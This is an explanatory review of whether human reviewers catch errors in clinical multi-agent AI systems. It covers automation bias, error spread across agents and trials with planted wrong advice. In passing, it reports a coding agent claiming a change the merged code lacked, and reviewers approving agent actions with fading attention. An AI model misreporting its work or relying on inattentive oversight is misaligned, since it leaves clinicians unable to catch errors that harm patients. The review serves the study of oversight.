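# Can human reviewers catch errors in multi-agent AI systems? Automation bias, traces, logs and checkpoints in clinical use

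## What the reviewer of a multi-agent system is asked to do

A multi-agent AI system is a set of programs that divide a task and pass results to one another to produce something such as a patient summary or a draft prescription. Organisations that use one usually place a person, the reviewer, at the end or at chosen points along the way to notice and correct errors. People call this "human oversight" or "a human in the loop", but both terms cover very different kinds of work. A physician who signs a discharge order, an engineer who follows a running system on a monitor and an auditor who reads last month's records all count as overseers, and they can catch quite different errors.

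### Agents, orchestrators, handoffs and traces

An agent is a program built on an AI model, now usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT, that carries out several steps towards a goal and uses tools along the way, such as a search of the patient record. Unlike chatbots, agents take actions. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) gives the example of a transcription error, which leaves a flawed note in older software but can end up in a medication order in an agentic workflow before any clinician steps in.

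When several agents share a task, one of them, the orchestrator, often directs the others. *Demo* (Blondeel, Preston and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator, which prepares patient summaries for molecular tumour boards, the meetings at which cancer specialists agree on a treatment. Its orchestrator selects the specialised agents that a case needs (patient history, radiology, clinical trials and so on), manages their turns and shared memory, and records the intermediate results. The work is divided to maintain performance under heavy workloads, and *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that orchestrated agents held their accuracy better than a single agent did.

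Many systems have no orchestrator in this sense and run their agents in a fixed order. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that 45% of published studies of clinical multi-agent systems used a sequential pipeline, 36% used a supervising agent, and 9% had several agents attempt the same task and then combined their answers.

A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input, and sometimes very little information passes through it. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan where the main model can send materials and instructions to a subagent and receives only the subagent's conclusion in return. This saves room in the main model's limited context, but the main model then continues from that conclusion without the pages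 it was based on.

A trace is the ordered record of what the agents did in one case. An output-only trace records what each agent produced but not the instructions and context it worked from. A full trace records each agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and configuration. A reader of an output-only trace can see that an agent reported normal kidney function, but not which laboratory result the agent was given.

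### How far clinical use has come

Hospitals have begun using systems of this kind, though mostly for peripheral tasks. In *Development, Evaluation, and Deployment of a Multi-Agent System for Thoracic Tumor Board*, Ellis-Caleo, Keyes and colleagues describe one in routine use at Stanford. The team began with a partly manual AI workflow that produced case summaries for display at the meeting. They then built several automated versions, compared them with physicians' summaries, and deployed and monitored the final version. LLENS has run on its hospital's network since 14 September 2026. Enda and colleagues are still building its connection to the patient record, so staff work with exported files. Its effects on users and their work have not yet been evaluated.

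Drafting discharge paperwork is an early use of clinical agents. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* reports on Y-KNOT, a Korean project whose agent drafts emergency-department discharge summaries inside the record system. It also drafts pre-anaesthesia assessments, from which the developers excluded everything that requires medical judgement, such as the anaesthesiologist's opinion. Stanford hospitalists also tried agent-written hospital summaries in a ten-week pilot, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

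Health systems are much further along in using AI agents for administration than for clinical care. In *Health systems scale AI agents*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, Utah-based Intermountain Health reported that an agent had sorted more than 150,000 IT incident tickets in five months, while an executive at Mass General Brigham said her organisation had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents.

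The evidence behind the clinical systems is thin. Xu and colleagues graded 29 agents on a four-step scale. Twenty were on the lowest step, with no peer-reviewed evaluation, and nine were on the second, which covers simulations and early observation. None reached the top two steps, which require a prospective study of clinical impact or a trial with patient outcomes. Their search ended in October 2025, before LLENS, but later reviews reached similar conclusions. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, found mostly technical validation and proof-of-concept work, and *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* found that studies rarely addressed clinical outcomes or safety.

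Blondeel and colleagues tested only the patient-history agent in Microsoft's orchestrator, using the records of 71 patients. Its summaries fully contained 84% of the most important facts, or 94% counting partial matches. The test involved no handoffs between agents. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that once models, data sources, tools and people form one sequence, evaluators have to judge the reliability of the whole. By that standard, the 84% describes one component and doesn't establish how reliable the full system is.

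At the Mayo Clinic, five physicians then rated summaries from the same orchestrator in 57 survey responses. Scores were moderately good, but *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator* states that the findings do not establish clinical safety or readiness for routine use. The physicians also encountered citations that did not reliably lead to the primary source, which makes a summary harder to check. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, an outside review, classes the product as an integration prototype. Neither the Microsoft test nor the Mayo test measured the catch rate, the share of wrong results that a reviewer identifies as wrong. Physicians' ratings of how factual a summary seems do not measure this, because a summary with a well-hidden error could still be rated highly.

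### A hypothetical discharge pipeline

In a hypothetical hospital, five agents work in sequence to prepare 200 discharges a day, and a physician signs off each case. One patient takes an anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting) that the kidneys clear from the body. The patient's kidney function has declined over the past year, so the usual full dose would now build up in the blood and could cause serious bleeding.

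| Agent | Task | What happens in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Record reader | Collects results, diagnoses and medicines from the patient record | Picks up a kidney-function value that is 14 months old |
| Medication reconciler | Settles the list of medicines for discharge | Keeps the anticoagulant at full dose |
| Dose checker | Tests each dose against the patient's data | Tests the dose against the same old value and passes it |
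| Summary writer | Writes the discharge summary | Includes the phrase "renal function normal" |
| Order drafter | Prepares the prescription for signature | Drafts an order for the full dose |

The physician sees the summary and the draft order, which agree with each other, but neither shows the age of the kidney value. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) describes a similar problem in a postoperative case, where an agent drafts medication advice from stale evidence and does not alert the clinical staff. Both cases are hypothetical, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

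### Approving actions, watching a run, reviewing a result

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. A hospital can arrange this oversight in several ways, and its choice determines what the reviewer sees.

The system can stop before each action and wait for permission. A checkpoint is any point where a system waits for a human decision or invites one. The reviewer can block an action by withholding approval, but each request shows only one small step. In the discharge case, the request might read "retrieve kidney function from the laboratory record", and a sensible physician would approve it. The problem is the date of the result, which comes back only after approval. Requests also pile up, and Mitchell and colleagues describe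 the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A person can also watch the run as it unfolds and interrupt when something looks wrong. This arrangement has the best chance of catching the old value as the record reader picks it up. But plans, tool calls and messages between components arrive faster than anyone can read them properly. Five agents handling 200 patients a day produce at least a thousand outputs, not counting the searches behind them.

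Reviewing only the finished result takes far less time, which is presumably why so many organisations choose it. Mitchell and colleagues hold that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors. They argue this in a position paper, and much of what it cites on agents comes from programmers supervising coding tools, so the claim is not based on measurements of clinical review. The discharge case still shows how it could be true. The summary reads fluently despite the error, and a reader who compares it with the order will find that they match.

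The discharge physician does two of these things with one signature. She reviews a finished summary and approves the prescription, which is the only action that can hurt the patient. She can stop the order, but she has very little of the information she would need to judge whether she should.

### Noticing, locating and stopping

The term "oversight" covers three different jobs: noticing that a result is wrong, finding where the error entered, and stopping or reversing the action before it does harm. Researchers call the second job failure attribution when it means identifying the responsible agent and step in a failed run. The definition from Mitchell and colleagues covers noticing and stopping, but does not list finding the source as a separate task. A hospital that buys "human oversight" may therefore get only one of the three and assume that it has the others.

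A reviewer can notice and stop an error without finding its cause. Suppose the physician remembers from the ward round that this patient's kidneys are failing, so she lowers the dose and signs. The patient is safe, but she has not found out that the record reader picks up old values, and no one else can learn this from her correction. The next case with an old kidney value goes through the same five agents to a colleague who was not on that ward round and may miss the error.

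Now suppose she signs the full dose instead, and a family doctor sees the bleeding two weeks later. An engineer opens a full trace and finds the 14-month-old value within minutes. This correctly identifies the source of the error, but too late to help the patient. The engineer may also not know which results the fault made wrong, because many patients' kidney function changes little in 14 months and an old value will often still lead to the right dose.

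Stopping can happen without either of the other two. If the hospital pharmacy holds every anticoagulant order until a new blood test comes back, the dangerous prescription does not go out, even if nobody suspected that the summary was wrong.

These jobs require different resources. To notice an error, the reviewer needs some evidence about the patient that did not pass through the agents. To attribute it, she needs the trace and time to read it. To stop the action, she needs authority over it and a delay long enough to use that authority. A physician about to sign has the authority, but whether she has the evidence depends on how the hospital has built her screen. She almost certainly lacks the time to read the trace.

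### Automation bias and complacency

Noticing is the job that psychologists and safety researchers have studied most. Their central term is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error). *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes both errors among participants using software that raises alerts about medication orders. Some acted on false alerts, and some overlooked dangerous prescriptions because no alert appeared.

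In the discharge pipeline, a physician can make both kinds of error with one signature. She makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong draft order, and an error of omission by failing to question the dose because the dose checker did not flag it. The wording of the summary may increase the risk of these errors. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

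Complacency, a related condition, is reduced monitoring of a system that is usually right, and it builds up over time. It affects how closely a person is still checking by the time a piece of advice arrives, whereas automation bias affects what they do with that advice. According to the same article, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, they have several tasks on hand at once, and their shift is nearly over. An afternoon of discharges fits this description fairly well. A more reliable pipeline can therefore have a less watchful reviewer, since every correct summary gives her a little more reason to read the next one quickly.

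Neither term quite covers a physician who reads every line carefully and signs anyway. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines commission errors narrowly, as following incorrect AI advice despite having clinical information that contradicts it. The discharge physician may have no such information. Under the broader definition, she still checked too little, because she could have opened the patient's record and looked at the date of the kidney value. But nothing on her screen gave her a reason to do that, and she would have to do it for every patient. If a hospital responds by training its physicians to be more alert, they will not catch this error unless they also open the record.

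## How errors start in one agent and pass through the others

The wrong dose in the discharge case starts with the record reader's old kidney value. The four agents after it do their jobs more or less correctly, but they work from that outdated value. Other errors start later, when an agent leaves something out of a message or ignores a correction. Researchers have begun to classify these failures and measure how far they spread, but mostly on coding tasks and test questions and hardly at all in hospitals.

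### What goes wrong in failed runs

Several of the newer studies start from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. With six expert annotators, the team studied traces from more than 200 tasks attempted by seven multi-agent frameworks. They used grounded theory, deriving their categories from the traces instead of starting with a fixed list, and refined the definitions over repeated rounds of annotation. Agreement between annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, on a scale that corrects for chance and where 1 is perfect.

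The 14 failure modes in the taxonomy fall into three groups. Specification or system-design failures come from how people set the system up, such as with ambiguous instructions or badly defined roles. Inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns between agents, such as two agents working from different readings of the same task. Task-verification failures are missing or inadequate checks. The groups' shares differ between versions of the work. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 42%, 37% and 21%, while Elina (2026), in *Maat*, cites 44%, 32% and 24% from the current revision.

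Verification has the smallest share in both versions, at about a quarter of failures, but better checks could prevent more than that because a good check can also stop an error that began in the design. The discharge error arguably belongs in two groups, because nobody told the record reader to reject old results and the dose checker did not check the date. The shares only break down the failures that occurred, so they don't measure how often a system fails.

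### Facts lost between agents

A single agent keeps everything it has read in one running memory. When several agents share the work, each has to compress its information into messages, and some of it is lost. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this a "coordination tax" in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The Hokkaido platform loses information by design, because the main model receives only a subagent's conclusion.

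Some of the clearest measurements of the harm from poor coordination come from programming. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The two features were compatible but touched overlapping code, so the agents had to coordinate. Each worked in its own copy of the program and could message the other at any time. The researchers then merged the two results and ran the tests for both features. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, leading models of 2025, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the success rate of a single agent that had to build both features itself.

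Letting agents exchange messages made no significant difference to their success, although they spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. Messaging did reduce conflicting edits. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would change but never discussed which values their code should use. Their edits did not conflict, but the task still failed. A handoff in the discharge pipeline can fail in a similar way if the record reader delivers a kidney value in the right field and unit but doesn't say how old the value is.

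Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed traces to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly announced its plan, and the other received the message but carried on as if that work were not happening. In 32% an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, for instance because a direct question got no answer. In one case of a broken promise, an agent reported a finished change that the merged code did not contain. Its partner could not detect this because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code. The summary writer in the discharge pipeline is in a similar position when it receives a "pass" from the dose checker without the data behind it.

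Larger teams did worse in a small test of 46 tasks, where success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. These agents were equals with no orchestrator. A pipeline that runs agents in a fixed order avoids some of their problems, such as two agents doing the same work, but each agent still receives claims from the previous one that it may have no way to check.

### Corrections that have no effect

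In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The questions came from medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other fields. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. Language models labelled the errors, and three people annotated each of 200 sample traces to check the labels.

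Failures of recovery appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. Typically, the agents had a correction or better evidence available but did not change their answer. Failures of agreement, such as settling on an answer too early, appeared in 83.4%.

Of 500 sampled debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2% still contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were as common in these as in the failed debates, at 35%. But early agreement occurred in 20% of the successful debates and 71% of the failed ones, and a wrong framing of the question persisted in 8% of the successful debates and 60% of the failed ones. Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful debates differ from failed ones in whether the agents recover from their mistakes. Part of this difference follows from the labels, since a debate that ends with the right answer must have recovered from any wrong answer along the way. The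 labelling model did not know how each debate had ended, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

An agent with the right answer often failed to persuade the others. Across all subjects, the majority was wrong at first but later recovered in 20.7% of debates, and it stayed wrong in 40.6%. Raising the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and the larger groups suppressed correct minority answers more often. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which criticism from other agents led the minority to abandon a correct view.

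The five discharge agents do not debate, so they cannot reach this kind of early agreement. But they have fewer chances to correct an error, because each agent acts once. If the summary writer finds a note about failing kidneys, the pipeline as described has no step for the medication reconciler to recheck the dose.

### Errors that get past a checking agent

A reviewing agent may fail to stop an error from spreading. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used multi-agent frameworks by planting one false statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the instructions of the agent that starts the work. In five of the six frameworks, every agent repeated the statement or relied on it, even in set-ups with an explicit reviewer or quality-assurance role.

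The test probably overstates how easily an agent accepts an ordinary mistake, because models are meant to follow their own instructions. It is better evidence of how an accepted error spreads than of how often agents accept errors.

In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, a false statement planted in that agent infected the whole system. When the researchers planted it in a worker instead, the infection rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because the error could spread only if the central agent adopted it. Delaying an intervention from step 2 to step 6 increased the work already containing the error from about one round to 3.9 rounds.

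Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model much like those for infectious disease. For each agent i, s_i(t) is the probability that it has adopted the error by round t:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − Π_j (1 − β · s_j(t))]

The product runs over the agents j whose output agent i reads. β is the probability that one of them passes the error on in a given round, and δ is the rate at which agents drop an error they have adopted, through self-correction or an outside check. The first term covers agents that keep the error, and the second covers agents that newly pick it up. For systems arranged as a chain, the best fit was β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005, so agents nearly always passed the planted error on and almost never dropped it. If the same β applied to the discharge pipeline and each agent acted once, an error in the record reader would survive all four handoffs in about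 72% of cases (0.92⁴).

In the model, a small error grows at first if β · ρ is greater than δ, where ρ measures how strongly the links between agents feed back into one another. This warning threshold is of little use for a strictly one-way pipeline, which has no loops. In that case ρ is zero and the formula predicts no growth, but a wrong value can still travel from the first agent to the last.

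Automated checks can also stop work that is correct. When Elina tested her company's rule-based checking tool in six simulated workflows, 35 of its 94 halts were false alarms.

### Why later agents make an error harder to see

Each agent can remove information a reviewer would need to notice the error. In the discharge case, the patient record stores the kidney value with its date. The record reader passes on the value without its date, and the dose checker converts it into a "pass". The summary writer then reduces this to "renal function normal", which leaves no number to compare with a new blood test. Finally, the order drafter writes out the full dose without mentioning the kidneys.

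Xie and colleagues would still count the order drafter as having adopted the error. Under their definition, an agent has adopted a false claim if its conclusion would not hold without that claim, even if the agent never repeats the claim. Someone who searches the trace for the wrong value can therefore miss agents that relied on it.

Hedges can also get lost as agents pass work along. In a second case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a sequential pipeline produced a confident probability even though its later stages had not checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. Pitre and colleagues found that debating agents grew more confident even when their answers were wrong, and advise against using an agent's stated confidence alone to decide which agent to trust.

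The remaining documents agree with one another. According to Elina, later agents may treat a wrong value as authoritative and build increasingly coherent output around it. For example, an invented discount can lead to an incorrect invoice. This is the reasoning behind her tests, not a result from them, but it fits the discharge case well. A physician who compares the summary with the order learns only that the later agents were consistent.

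### Why agreement between similar agents is weak evidence

Agreement between two agents is good evidence only if they could have gone wrong separately. The medication reconciler and the dose checker rely on the same wrong input, so they would agree even if they ran on different models or the hospital bought the dose checker from a different company.

Agents can also make the same mistake with a correct input. Copies of one model have the same training, so they probably have the same gaps. If one copy misreads an unusual abbreviation in a laboratory report, a second copy checking the reading may well misread it too.

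Direct evidence for this is limited. Pitre and colleagues found that teams built on a single model had more recovery failures than mixed teams, though fewer communication failures. They suggest that agents sharing a model coordinate easily but also share blind spots. Their agents ran on open-weight models (which anyone can download), some of them quite small. The comparison also does not measure how often two copies give the same wrong answer. Giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on failures, so there is little reason to think that labeling a copy of a model the checker makes it independent.

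### The arithmetic for five agents

The number of discharges these errors affect depends on how the errors combine. Suppose each of the five agents introduces a consequential error in 1% of cases, a rate assumed here for illustration. A consequential error is one that makes the final result wrong unless someone corrects it.

If five agents each have a 1% error rate and their errors are independent, all five get a case right with probability 0.99⁵ = 0.951. The other 4.9% of cases, or 9.8 of 200 discharges a day, contain at least one error. This is close to the maximum of 5%, which would occur if no two agents erred on the same case. Elina gives the general formula, pⁿ for n steps that each succeed with probability p, and warns that independence is unrealistic when agents reuse one another's output.

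Fewer discharges are wrong when the agents tend to fail on the same cases. In the extreme case, all five agents fail on the same 1% of cases, and only two discharges a day are wrong. Those two are very hard to spot, however, because no agent has produced anything that contradicts the error.

Having one agent check another is less effective when their errors are correlated. Suppose two agents each get the same question wrong in 1% of cases, and one checks the other. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, cases. At 200 discharges a day, that is one every 50 days. If half of each agent's errors have a shared cause, both are wrong in about 0.5% of cases, or one discharge a day. In the second case, a hospital that multiplied the two error rates would underestimate how often both agents are wrong by a factor of 50.

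A later agent may also correct some of the errors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models this with a central agent that detects a share d of the other agents' errors. Each agent's 1% error rate then falls to 1% × (1 − d), and the share of affected cases becomes 1 − (1 − 0.01 × (1 − d))⁵. The table applies this formula to the discharge pipeline, with daily figures calculated from unrounded percentages.

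| Assumption | Cases with an uncorrected error | Of 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no correction | 4.9% | 9.8 |
| Half of each agent's errors strike all five at once | 3.0% | 5.9 |
| All errors strike all five at once | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| Independent errors; a sixth agent catches half and adds none | 2.5% | 5.0 |
| Independent errors; a sixth agent catches half and adds its own 1% | 3.5% | 6.9 |
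| Independent errors; the dose checker catches half of those from the two agents before it | 3.9% | 7.9 |

A sixth agent with its own 1% error rate has to catch about a fifth of the existing errors to keep the overall error rate from rising. The last row shows how much error remains when the checker is in the middle of the pipeline, where it can't catch mistakes made later in the summary or the order.

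Using a single value of d for every kind of error is also a simplification, because an agent might catch most misspelt drug names but no outdated blood results. The dose checker's d is zero for the error in the discharge case.

### When several agents make fewer errors

Dividing the work among agents sometimes helps. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. The multi-agent systems performed up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, but up to 70.0% worse on planning tasks in which each step constrains the next. None of the six sets of tasks was clinical. A discharge seems to involve both kinds of work, since one agent can collect results while another collects medicines, but the right dose depends on what both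 of them found.

Central coordination also seems to limit the growth of errors. Kim and colleagues report that errors within the traces grew by a factor of 4.4 when a central agent validated the others' work and by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked without communicating. These factors don't mean 4 or 17 times as many wrong results. A single agent that fails on more than 6% of tasks cannot fail 17.2 times as often, and failure rates in these tests were evidently much higher, since adding agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on about 45% of tasks.

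Errors can fade as text moves down a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as vaccines and black holes, with each agent refining the earlier answers. They scored every text from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning fluent claims without factual support. In the three-agent chains, the score dropped from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents apparently removed many unsupported claims but lost a few correct facts.

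Agents in these chains had two advantages over those in the discharge pipeline. Each received the original question and every earlier answer, whereas a discharge agent may receive only the last agent's conclusion. The topics were also ones covered in a model's training. A model can correct a false statement about photosynthesis from what it has learned, but it has to check the record to find out what a patient's kidney function was this morning.

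The debate experiments also suggest that evidence matters more than the number of agents. Agents recovered from a wrong first majority much more often on medical questions, where the discussions drew more on evidence. The first majority was wrong and then recovered in 56.2% of debates, and it stayed wrong in 36.6%. Access to evidence had the largest effect of all the design choices that Pitre and colleagues compared. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting agents search for documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. For the discharge pipeline, a dose checker that fetches the latest kidney result itself would therefore probably do more good than a sixth agent that reads the same summary.

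## How often clinicians notice wrong automated advice

Once the dose checker has approved the full anticoagulant dose, only the physician who signs the discharge can still stop it. Researchers have studied how often clinicians notice such errors by mixing wrong advice with correct advice and recording how the clinicians respond. The results vary widely. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists correctly read about a fifth of the cases in which the advice was wrong. In another, radiologists overrode about 70% of a language model's wrong diagnoses. Much of the difference seems to depend on who checks the advice and what they can check it against.

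### Experiments that plant wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram appeared next to a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. They made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

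Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, an inexperienced reader rated two or three of the 12 wrongly advised mammograms correctly, and a very experienced reader five or six.

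These figures only approximate a catch rate, because a reader who rejects the AI's wrong category but picks another wrong one has noticed the error and still counts as a failure. The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not measure how well the radiologists read without AI, so part of the drop may come from losing correct help and only part from following wrong help. Sánchez adds that the readings had no clinical consequences and that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can sway even very experienced readers, but it does not show how often this happens in routine screening.

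In a smaller study that did include unaided reading, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that on cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, eye-tracking showed that the readers also looked at these cases less closely with the prompts. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only ten readers and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Still, the same readers found most of these cancers unaided, so missing them with the prompts was an error of omission.

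Physicians trained to use AI can still follow a language model's wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

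Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% on average in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group with planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

The averages appear to cover all six cases, although the two groups received different advice in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians who received planted errors got the leading diagnosis right in about 62% of the affected cases. That is much better than the mammogram readers did, but some of these physicians may never have opened the wrong recommendations.

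Wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below its unaided level. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent. The problem may therefore not be specific to AI, in which case reminding reviewers that AI makes mistakes addresses only part of it.

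### Studies in which review seems to work

Clinicians can also do better with an imperfect AI system than without one. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, an experimental medical system built on Google's Gemini model. Specialists who did not know which assessments were AI-assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones.

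The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in AMIE's output in 6.5% of cases. This figure counts only the hallucinations they noticed, so it cannot support O'Sullivan and colleagues' conclusion that cardiologists identify most hallucinations.

The cardiologists may have caught anywhere from about a third to all of AMIE's serious errors. They reported significant hallucinations in seven cases, and the specialists found significant errors in 14 of the assisted assessments. The catch rate is about a third (7 of 21) if all 14 came from further AMIE errors that the cardiologists overlooked, and could be 100% if none did.

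One cardiologist did catch an error very similar to the one in the discharge case. AMIE had no access to the dates of imaging tests. Two tests gave different values for how well a patient's heart was pumping, and AMIE concluded that one must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were accurate, because the patient had been treated between the tests. The cardiologists in the trial had the original reports and images alongside AMIE's assessment, but the discharge physician sees neither the kidney value nor its date unless she opens the record.

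*For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This may be close to the best case for a reviewer, because a clinician checking a note she dictated already knows what it should say.

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that doctors were adopting AI text. Their outpatient trial in western China followed 2,069 patients, who each saw one of 111 specialists. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, with or without help from staff. The chatbot wrote a referral report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests, which the specialist read before the consultation.

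If the specialists had simply adopted these reports, their notes might have differed recognisably from notes about the other patients. But a statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling the two apart, which Tao and colleagues call compelling evidence against direct adoption.

That conclusion seems too strong. The specialists read the reports on the patient's phone, an arrangement meant to prevent copying, and spent about 15 seconds on each. If a specialist accepts a wrong diagnosis and writes it up in her own words, a classifier may find no sign of the report's influence. The diagnoses in the reports and the specialists' notes agreed in 66.7% of the cases compared, and in most of the rest the notes had no diagnosis. Agreement could mean that both were right or that the specialist had followed a wrong report. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial does not show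 how often specialists catch them.

### Errors flagged and errors missed in the Stanford pilot

The Stanford pilot of agent-written summaries is the closest of these studies to the discharge pipeline. Writing a discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to Stanford University (2026). The pilot's tool, MedAgentBrief, drafted a summary each night from the patient's admission history and latest note. It then revised the draft against the other notes in chronological order, added citations and emailed it to the physician, who could choose whether to use it.

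TechTarget reports that the tool produced 1,274 drafts for 11 physicians over ten weeks, covering 384 discharges. The physicians used its text in 57% of cases. They gave safety feedback on 100 summaries and flagged omissions in 25% of them, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated about 88% as having no potential for harm. They thought one summary was likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators judged that it posed no risk.

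These percentages count only the errors that a physician noticed. Suppose physicians flagged inaccuracies in 20 of 100 summaries. If they caught 80% of the inaccurate summaries, then 25 were inaccurate and they missed five. If they caught 50%, then 40 were inaccurate and they missed 20. The feedback can't distinguish between these cases, because it includes only what the physicians caught.

The harm ratings have the same weakness, since they leave out any danger the physician did not notice. The study also describes the omissions as "identifiable during physician review", but it could only examine omissions a physician had already identified.

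The count of omissions is probably the least complete of the three. *For the record* explains that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. Omissions also outnumbered hallucinations in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, where ten physicians commenting on 147 AI summaries of patient charts noted 46 omissions and five hallucinations. This study also does not count the errors the physicians missed, so the real difference could be even larger.

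Some indirect evidence suggests that the Stanford physicians checked the drafts carefully. They saved an average of only 2.9 minutes per summary, which was not a significant saving, so they may have spent much of the remaining time reading and correcting. But nearly a third of them believed they were saving more than 15 minutes per summary, so a hospital that wants to know how long its physicians spend checking should measure the time rather than rely on their estimates.

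### Experience and the difficulty of checking

Experience helps more on some tasks than on others. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case was a written report with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The estimate was suitable in one version of the case and misleading in the other, and each resident saw only one version.

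Among residents early in their training, the share of correct management decisions fell from 77.3% with suitable estimates to 45.3% with misleading ones. In the cancer cases, where the misleading estimate was too low, it fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Among advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, the overall share barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. Median confidence in the misleading estimates, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3 among the early-stage residents and 1 among the advanced ones.

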